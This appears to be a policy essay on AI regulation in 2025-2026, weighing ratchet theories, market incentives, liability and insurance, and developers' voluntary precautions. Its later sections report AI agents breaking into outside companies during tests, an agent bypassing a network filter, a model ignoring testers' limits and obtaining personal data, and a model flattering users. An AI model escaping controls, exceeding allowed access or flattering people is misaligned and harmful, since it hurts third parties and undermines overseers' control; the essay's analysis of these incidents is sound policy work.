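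On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to his letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

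At the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners, but it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with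 staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The June case is a problem for accelerationists who hope to avoid government control by refusing the first safety law. The United States had no federal AI safety statute, and its president had promised not to require licences, yet officials took two products off the market in one evening. An estimate of how much a safety law would raise the risk of heavy-handed control has to start from the risk that already exists without one.

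The case also supports part of what accelerationists fear. Officials stretched the meaning of "export" much as the FDA had once stretched the meaning of "drug". When they withdrew the control, they kept some concessions, including a promise about models that did not yet exist. This is a small example of Higgs's pattern. Hoefer adds that a series of individual decisions can work like a rule without the public consultation that a rule would need.

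Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair statutory process. Anthropic would benefit from such a process, as the terms of its later AEGIS draft show, but its argument is still sound, though incomplete. A statute could specify the dangers that justify a suspension and what officials must prove, and give the affected company a quick appeal. But that alone would not have prevented the June directive, because Commerce would have kept its export powers. Congress would have to limit those powers too, and would then be relying on the new law to cover every real emergency.

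### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes the four layers of checks in the one-page document. Each company should have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor to assess both the controls and the team, and a committee of independent board members to read the results.

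Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so it is not in the table. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord says its measures could eventually become laws or regulations. Believers in the ratchet would take this as an admission that it exists. Signatories could also use the Accord to argue that no law is necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument when it asked California to treat voluntary agreements as compliance. People with different views may have signed the Accord because it can be used either way.

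### Bills that have not passed

Congress had enacted none of the following proposals by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Stage reached | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March | Published draft | Overrides only laws that conflict with it |
| Great American AI Act, June | House draft, since split into 11 bills | Freezes state rules on building AI for three years |
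| FRONTIER Act, July | In a House committee | Bars new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November rewrite | Published outline | Stricter state laws survive |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Still under negotiation in September | Blocks state enforcement on certain AI risks |

Under the June House draft, both the preemption clause and the audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Ratchet theorists recommend this kind of sunset clause. The draft ran to 269 pages and could have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, split it into separate bills. In July the House Science Committee passed the bills it received, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the floor by 17 September. The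 safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was waiting for a hearing.

The Senate talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Government auditors could test products themselves, and companies could go to federal court if the government blocked a release. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. Because officials and judges decide what such a loose standard requires, it can tighten without a new vote more easily than a list of specific duties could.

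Thune said of frontier models that "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Trump said the same day that existing powers were enough. By the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that he and Klobuchar had not agreed on a text, and the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

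### After January 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the midterms, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will expire, so sponsors will have to introduce them again, and Democrats will choose which ones committees take up.

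Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. That would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans already support AI rules, and Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). A law that Trump opposes would need many more Republicans than have spoken up so far.

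The election has already changed the text of the leading bill. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The proposal grew within four months of its introduction, as the ratchet theory would predict, but it grew because voters had changed the balance of power in Congress. A Republican victory would probably have narrowed it.

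Democrats had not agreed on preemption or on whether to create a new Senate committee for AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Incoming chairs who want to keep AI under their committees have been lobbying against a special House panel. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain because the parties will share power.

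Investigations and state laws don't need Trump's signature, and Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. AI safety rules therefore look likelier to expand in the states than in Washington in 2027, unless Trump decides he wants a federal law limiting the states.

### Mission creep

Mission creep is the spread of a rule or agency to purposes it was not set up for, as in Sacks's prediction that a model-testing agency would start to police misinformation. The catastrophic-risk laws have not spread in this way so far. California's SB 53 still concerns deaths, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its whistleblower protections are a labour rule of sorts, but they were in the law from the start and protect people who report those same dangers.

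Rules on bias, labour and children came through other statutes. Colorado passed its discrimination law sixteen months before SB 53 became law, so the safety law can't have led to it. California passed a separate law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Connecticut's SB 5 covers AI in employment, consumer services and products for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). A company that must obey all of these laws may not care that they are separate, but the separation matters for the theory because legislators would have had much the same reasons to pass them if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

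Some measures were broad from the start. Biden's order covered discrimination, workers and the labelling of AI-generated content as well as dangerous models. When Trump revoked it, the reporting duties ended with the rest of the order, so breadth made the safety rules easier to attack.

The EU AI Act developed in the opposite direction from the one accelerationists describe. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 to deal with products and fundamental rights, and negotiators added the duties on the most powerful general models later, after ChatGPT appeared. The Omnibus bans did widen the Act after it became law, but they added to its existing list of prohibited practices and did not change the rules on systemic risk.

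Republican proposals come closest to putting political content into AI rules. Blackburn's draft would require audits of high-risk systems for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, alongside child-safety rules and a right to control one's likeness, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Trump's December order told officials to look for state laws that distort "truthful outputs". Laws against political bias and laws against misinformation both make the government a judge of what a model may output. Sacks reasonably warns about officials who want to edit AI's opinions, but he applies the warning to only one party.

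The June directive is the clearest case of mission creep in the table. Officials used export controls to recall a product at home, though the administration had promised a hands-off approach to AI.

### Reversals

Six of the seven contractions undid or softened an earlier entry in the table. The exception is Trump's December order, which targets state laws without repealing any. All three expansions from before 2025 were later cut back. Biden's order lasted fifteen months, Colorado's law was first delayed after about the same time, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules after almost two years. This record counts against the theory that precaution seldom shrinks.

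The theory fits the overall level of regulation better. In October 2023 no American state had a law aimed at frontier models, and now three do. The EU has since adopted binding duties for the most powerful models. Most of the reversals were partial. Colorado kept a law, New York kept its disclosure duties and gained an office, and the EU changed the dates. Even Biden's order, the only measure repealed completely, was followed by a voluntary version under the president who repealed it.

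The return of model reviews is harder to explain by the mechanisms in the theory. Trump had removed the programme, so no agency was defending its budget and no auditors were protecting a business. His officials resumed reviewing models after seeing what Mythos could do, and someone who had never heard of Biden's order might have made the same choice. Where the rules grew, new evidence about AI seems to have mattered at least as much as earlier rules.

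Ordinary politics also helps explain why the rules contracted. Companies and investors lobbied against several of them, elections changed who was in charge, and legislators who had acted early found their laws hard to apply. These pressures will not always weaken rules. Higgs also expected the largest growth in government to follow a crisis. After the attack on Hugging Face, the federal government produced a voluntary one-page accord, but a disaster that killed people could be a better test of his prediction.

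Counting every change equally also hides differences in size. Postponing the EU's whole high-risk regime counts as one contraction, and banning one type of image generator counts as one expansion. Weighting the entries by compliance cost might show that governments loosened rules more than they tightened them in 2026, while counting only the rules for frontier models would show the reverse.

The table can't yet show the kind of slow growth that happened in drug regulation, where applications grew much longer over twenty years under an unchanged Act. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and New York's new office has not begun enforcement. Officials in Sacramento or Albany could ask for longer safety plans each year, or for plans on new subjects, without a new law, and a count of legislation would not include those changes.

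## The argument that markets supply the safety customers want

An accelerationist can accept that tested AI sells better and still oppose every safety law. On this view, companies will provide safety without a law if it is profitable, so the law is unnecessary. Any safety they provide only because of a law must cost them more than it earns, so it doesn't help progress.

### How markets produce safety

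Andreessen's argument relies on customers leaving careless sellers, but not every customer has to understand AI for this to work. A bank with its own security staff can test a model before signing a contract. Because the developer sells much the same model to everyone, a dentist who can't run such tests still gets the improvements the bank demanded.

A seller with a bad reputation loses future customers as well as present ones. Dean Ball expects developers to depend heavily on reputation when they sell to companies in regulated industries. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a respected certificate may matter more to developers than an ordinary government fine. For example, a developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue would lose $1.3 billion a year if its revenue fell by 2 per cent, while the FRONTIER Act's maximum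 fine of $1 million a day for a single violation would take more than three years to reach that amount.

Large buyers can also write safety into contracts. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, point out that Nike, Apple and Walmart use supply contracts to set rules on workplace safety and child labour in places where governments enforce few. After the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, H&M and other European retailers signed an accord that let arbitrators enforce safety commitments. The people in danger were not the retailers' customers, so private contracts can sometimes protect outsiders. But the retailers signed the accord only after the deaths, so it is a poor model for preventing a disaster that might kill millions.

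Many accelerationists also accept lawsuits, since courts apply general laws and don't make anyone wait for permission. Gregory Dickinson, for example, prefers the law of negligence and contract. Insurance can put a price on the threat of a lawsuit, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to study them and charge careless companies more. *Foom Liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whoever is financially responsible will study the risks more carefully than politicians would.

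### When safety pays the industry but not the company

The dilemma assumes that any profit from safety goes to the company that paid for it. Raimondo's argument about trust suggests that competitors can profit too. If one developer's testing makes a nervous hospital manager more willing to use AI, she may buy from another developer that did no testing.

Suppose two developers of equal size can each spend $60 million a year on independent tests. Each set of tests makes the public more willing to use AI and so adds $80 million to the industry's profits, which the developers share equally. The table shows each developer's net gain in millions of dollars.

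| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gains 20, B gains 20 | A loses 20, B gains 40 |
| A does not test | A gains 40, B loses 20 | Neither gains anything |

A is $20 million better off if it doesn't test, whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so neither tests. A law that made both test would leave each with $20 million more than it has now, so safety can be profitable for companies and still need a law to bring it about. A company that lobbied for this law would be serving its own interest and everyone else's.

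The result depends on the numbers. If tests also won A more than $20 million of business from customers who wanted a tested model, A would pay for them without a law. A developer with 80 per cent of the market would gain $64 million from its own $60 million of tests, so it wouldn't need a law either. The problem is worst when several similar companies compete and buyers don't distinguish between them.

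Companies can sometimes solve the problem of shared risk themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one would hurt them all. Oversight by a federal regulator gave them another reason to cooperate.

A race between developers can produce the same trap. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two companies competing for a large prize, where skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If nobody checks on them and skipping precautions makes them 10 per cent faster, both would be better off being careful once the risk of disaster passes about 9 per cent, ignoring the cost of the precautions. But companies that copy whatever has paid best for others will usually keep taking the risk until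 it reaches about 70 per cent. These figures count only the companies' own winnings, so including harm to anyone else would widen the gap. The model is very simple, and real companies have slower and more cautious ways of deciding than copying one another.

### When buyers cannot see what they are buying

A market rewards safety only if buyers can recognise it. The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Suppose a safe AI tool costs $60 to supply and is worth $100 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs $40 and is worth $50. If half the tools are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $75. At that price, a seller makes $15 on a safe tool and $35 on an unsafe one. Sellers switch to unsafe tools, buyers notice that tools have got worse, and the price falls to $50, which is less than a safe tool costs to supply. Buyers end up without safe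 tools even though they were willing to pay for them.

Markets have partial remedies. A developer can promise to compensate customers for leaked data, a promise that a careless rival could not afford to match. Independent testers can also sell their assessments. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical goods in the 1890s with money from insurers, and shoppers came to look for its name though no law required them to.

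Testing a frontier model is harder than testing a consumer product such as a lamp. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the access for free, and METR relied on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. Few customers could pay for an investigation like this, and none could carry it out against a developer's wishes.

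### When the loss is larger than the company

Even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The law can make a developer compensate strangers it harms, but only up to the value of what the developer owns. A company with $20 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion of damage will go bankrupt after paying 2 per cent of it. Legal scholars call such a company judgment-proof.

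Suppose a company chooses to spend *s* million dollars on safety. The chance of a disaster is *p* = 0.05*e*^(−0.01*s*), so it is 5 per cent if the company spends nothing, and each extra million cuts the remaining risk by about 1 per cent. A disaster would cause damage *L* of $1 trillion, and the company would bear a share *b* of it. The company minimises *s* + *bpL*, its safety spending plus its own expected loss.

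A company keeps spending on safety until another million dollars saves it only a million in expected losses. This happens when 0.01*bpL* = 1, where *p* is the remaining risk, *L* is the total loss and *b* is the share of that loss the company bears. With *L* at 1,000,000 (in millions of dollars), *p* = 0.0001/*b*. A company that bears the whole loss therefore spends about $621 million and leaves a risk of 0.01 per cent. A company that would go bankrupt after paying 2 per cent of the loss spends about $230 million and leaves a risk of 0.5 per cent, fifty times as high. If it spent another $391 million, the public's expected loss would fall by $4.9 billion. A company with $2 billion or less to lose would spend nothing.

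These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how likely such a disaster is or how quickly spending reduces the risk. But if precautions work gradually, a company that bears a smaller share of the loss will spend less on preventing the disaster.

An accelerationist could answer that leading developers now have a great deal to lose. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, so a disaster that destroyed the company would cost its shareholders more than the $1 trillion in the example. This is a good reason to expect the largest companies to take more care than a struggling one, provided investigators could trace the disaster to the right developer. The same reasoning counts against exempting small firms to protect competition, since they have the least to lose.

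### Which kinds of safety customers pay for

The market argument is much stronger for some kinds of AI safety than for others.

| Kind of safety | Who suffers when it fails | Will customers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, such as not inventing figures | Mainly the customer | Yes |
| Data protection | The customer, and people whose records it holds | Mostly |
| Brand safety, such as a shop's chatbot not insulting shoppers | The customer | Yes |
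| Preventing biological misuse | Strangers, possibly in other countries | Hardly at all |
| Preventing cyberattacks | Whoever the attacker chooses | Yes for their own systems, rarely for anyone else's |
| Keeping control of the model | The customer if an agent deletes its files, strangers if it escapes | Only in part |

Accelerationists have good reason to call a special AI law redundant for reliability and brand safety. The case is less clear for data protection, because a hospital guards its patients' records partly to avoid penalties under privacy law. Some of the customer demand for safety therefore exists because of older regulation.

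Customers may pay to avoid some precautions. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses uses computing time and occasionally blocks a vaccine researcher, while the people it protects will never know it protected them. A rival without the filter can offer a cheaper model that refuses fewer requests.

Work on one kind of safety can help another. A developer that teaches its agents to follow instructions so that they don't delete a customer's files may also make them less likely to escape. Amodei put a similar idea to Yudkowsky in 2013. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when they had no customer who might have complained or cancelled a contract.

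### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic want to keep competition but make safety compulsory. The government would set a required result, such as an acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later.

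Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry committees have the skill, they argue, but no right to settle political questions such as what counts as unfair discrimination. They propose that the government set the goals and private regulators find the methods. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but not on the level of safety, which the government would set.

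Their example is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. An expert panel would license only testers whose methods gave high confidence that a model could resist the strongest known attempts to get this help from it. The panel would keep re-examining the testers and could replace its general standard with specific measurements as it learned more.

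An accelerationist could accept much of this. Officials would not design the tests or manage the queue, and a developer stuck with a slow regulator could switch to another, which answers some of Sacks's complaint about the DMV. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, but in 2024 he called for a competitive market in AI testing companies. In his June essay, Amodei accepts testing by either a government agency or authorised private organisations. An accelerationist would still reject compulsion, especially if officials could keep adding to the list of required results.

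Regulators that depend on the companies they inspect have failed before. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit rating agencies, which gave high grades to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis while the sellers of those investments were paying them. They also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after the government had let Boeing do much of its own safety certification. The problem could be worse in AI, because if only about five companies train the most powerful models, a tester that loses one client may lose a fifth of its income.

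Bova and his colleagues think the government should also pay the private regulators, and that how it pays them matters a great deal. If regulators earned a bounty for each unsafe company they caught, developers facing a good regulator would become careful, and the regulator would then catch nobody, earn nothing and have no reason to stay good. They recommend paying each regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. This requires the government to keep enough expertise to discover such mistakes.

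### Private governance

Under Ball's voluntary plan, a government commission would license private bodies to certify AI developers against safety and security standards, with yearly audits. In exchange, a certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model escaping during testing.

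He thinks lawsuits are a poor way to handle misuse of AI because it is a general technology, like electricity or the telephone. Nobody can sue the phone company over a fraud committed by telephone. Lawyers also go after whoever has the most money. If a Chinese start-up built a careless agent on one of Anthropic's models, he expects the victims to sue Anthropic, even if the company had little to do with the harm. He adds that victims receive only about half of the compensation from American injury lawsuits.

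Many developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball would let the commission revoke that certifier's licence after serious negligence, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

This should be the easiest middle position for accelerationists to accept, because companies join by choice, certifiers compete, and the reward is protection from lawsuits. Safety advocates have more to worry about. In the spending example, the protection would cut the developer's share of the loss from misuse to almost nothing, so any further precautions would have to come from the certifier's standard. It would also attract the wrong companies, since a developer with few assets has little to fear from lawsuits and so little reason to join. Ball suggests a variant in which protection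 weakens or ends above some level of damage, such as $500 million, which would keep some legal pressure on developers in the worst cases.

California has adopted part of the idea. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, was the source of SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The law, which Newsom signed in September, requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to approve independent verifiers. But nobody has to hire one, and according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court may treat an audit only as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm. Without the legal protection Ball promised, a developer's main reasons to pay for an audit are to reassure customers and to have some evidence in court. The law will test the market argument, since companies can decide for themselves whether this kind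 of certificate is worth buying.

### Liability and insurance

Others would rely on courts and insurers to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company was careless, but under strict liability the company pays however careful it was. In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that American law already applies strict liability to unfamiliar dangers such as dynamite and pet tigers, where it is hard to judge how much care is enough. He thinks the same rule should apply to "foom", slang for an AI suddenly improving itself far beyond human control.

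Strict liability does not help if the company is bankrupt or nobody is left to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes this point in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) and proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm the victim suffered. Courts would impose them after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Hanson likewise wants larger penalties for closer misses. In the earlier example, a disaster would leave $980 billion that the company could not pay. If there were a hundred near misses for every disaster, a penalty of $9.8 billion for each would make up the difference, and the company could afford it. If there were only ten, each penalty would have to be $98 billion, far more than the company has. The method therefore depends on many near misses occurring before a disaster.

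Compulsory insurance would make more money available to compensate for damage. The LessWrong post proposes requiring the most ambitious AI developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. If insurance raised what the company in the example stood to lose from $20 billion to $100 billion, and its premiums reflected its precautions exactly, it would spend about $391 million on safety and the risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. If the insurer charged a flat premium instead, the company would have little reason to be careful because the insurer would pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that how hard insurers work to reduce losses depends on the type of customer and risk. It also discusses overconfident founders in a young industry.

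Insurers may refuse to cover a risk. In 1957 they would cover only $60 million of damage from a nuclear accident, so Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited operators' liability to the combined $560 million. Ball notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day-care centres and others unable to afford or even find insurance. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* adds that wider liability would make it much more expensive to compensate victims through insurance.

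An accelerationist could like this approach because nobody needs permission to release a model, and careful developers pay less. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) adds to the appeal by proposing to relax some rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars, while requiring insurance for certain uses of AI. But $100 billion of compulsory cover would be a much larger barrier to a new competitor than any safety report, and the LessWrong writer's first reaction to Hanson's proposal was that it amounted to a near-total ban on the most advanced AI.

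## What developers have done about safety without a legal mandate

If markets supply safety, companies should be taking precautions that no law requires. AI developers took several in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the main ones, along with a promise that Anthropic withdrew. The last column lists events around the time of each decision, which are clues to its cause but not proof.

| Date | Decision | Circumstances |
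|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic postpones Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about a week | Safety staff fear that it could help make biological weapons |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o | Users ridicule the model's flattery |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Rivals are close behind |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | The model proves very good at finding software flaws |
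| Aug 2026 | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Its agents have attacked Hugging Face |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promises to admit embedded evaluators | The same attack, and a public resignation from Anthropic |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI pauses more work and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent evades network controls, and researchers raise concerns about the new model |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model and pauses general releases of frontier models | It has just listed its shares, and Democrats have won the midterms |

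Decisions that follow an accident are the hardest to interpret, because a company may be acting to keep its customers, to prevent new legislation, or in response to its own staff's fears.

### Flattery and a bioweapons scare

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Within days people were posting conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, sooner than a regulator could have ordered it to.

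Customers had also helped cause the problem, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like hearing that they are right, so the model learned to agree with them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the new version because users in a trial liked it. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, enough subscribers missed the old model that OpenAI brought it back for them.

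The correction was quick because users could see the fault in their own conversations, but they can't see whether a model would help someone make a weapon. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff told Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might do so. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were rushing to release their own models. He postponed the release for nearly a week of tests, a decision he called painful. The tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing a Bloomberg report.

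The threat of regulation was low at the time, since Trump had just revoked Biden's reporting rules and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The delay is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes protect strangers without pressure from the law or customers. But it lasted only a week, and because the tests were reassuring, Amodei never had to decide whether to hold back a model that had failed them.

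### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's staff applied its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023. The policy sorts models into safety levels. At level 2, a model's advice on biological weapons is unreliable or no better than a web search. At level 3, its advice could substantially help someone with basic technical training. The policy required Anthropic to respond to a level 3 model by adding protections, such as blocking dangerous answers and guarding the model against theft, or else by postponing the release or deliberately weakening the model.

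In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the level 3 protections. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before reaching level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not fully kept that promise. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated because it had changed the system in October 2024.

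Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with version 3 of the policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead to pause.

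No regulator asked for this change. Anthropic feared that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, the same trap that Bova and his colleagues found in their model of two racing companies. In October, Nathan Calvin included the change in his list of complaints against Anthropic, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", alongside the policy, and that it contained nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. Mowshowitz described this in thezvi as one submission for the law and another "for real". California's SB 53 may have encouraged Anthropic to write two documents, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Since developers choose what to promise, this gives them a reason to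 promise less in that framework. Accelerationists could cite this as a case of a mandate weakening a voluntary commitment, although Anthropic was also weakening the commitment that California couldn't enforce.

Anthropic did keep its protections against biological misuse. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Customers have little reason to pay for these filters, so the market argument doesn't explain why Anthropic keeps them. The better explanation is that its leaders think the filters matter.

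### Limits on Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. A general release would have brought in more money at first. But many of the organisations that wanted this head start were the large technology companies and banks that AI developers most want as customers, so in this case restraint pleased important buyers as well as protecting other people.

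The limits lasted about two months in their original form, until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. The Commerce Department's export controls that month suggest officials didn't think the company's own precautions were enough.

### Attacks during testing

The breaches of 2026 are the strongest evidence against relying on the market. In July Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems, and about a week later OpenAI said its own AI was responsible. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August Meta admitted that its Muse model had hacked another company after a testing contractor mistakenly gave the model internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases along with Google's, which came to light in September.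 Gemini had broken into three companies in May, one by guessing passwords and the others by using credentials it found in a public repository.

All these attacks happened in tests that customers never see. The precaution that failed at Meta and Anthropic, keeping a model off the internet during a hacking test, costs little compared with training the model. When several rich companies fail at such a cheap safeguard, it is more likely that nobody had a strong enough reason to check than that they decided the safeguard wasn't worth the money.

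How the public found out also matters. Hugging Face itself detected the intruder in its systems. Anthropic reported the results of its review nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted the review. Google disclosed its breaches only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Calvin adds that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back.

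More details emerged in the prospectus that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. Four of Anthropic's models had reached real systems outside their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed its settings and obtained someone's personal data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) described these incidents as previously undisclosed, though they may overlap with the breaches that Anthropic announced in July. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so a legal mandate helped reveal facts that the public had not learned from voluntary reports.

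### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI took its largest precautions after its own accidents. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began giving selected customers access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

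The new safeguards soon failed when, on 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

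Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within the limits its testers set. This is one of the better cases for the market argument. A company that buys an AI agent to update its accounts does not want the agent to go through its payroll too, so a model that ignores its limits is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The decision also hurt OpenAI competitively, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only days earlier.

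OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC on 15 September that slower releases would not harm revenue growth because the AI already available could do so much, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. If she is right, developers could be much more cautious than most of them are without hurting their revenue growth. But OpenAI was seeking tens of billions of dollars from investors at the time, which gave her a reason to reassure them.

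Sam Altman was less confident that investors and safety go together. He postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, saying the company would not list until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reported his worry that an earlier listing could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. Accelerationists who expect shareholders to demand careful companies have to explain why one of the best-placed executives expects the opposite. Altman may have had other reasons to wait, and he was still raising private money, but he is unlikely to have invented this one to please investors.

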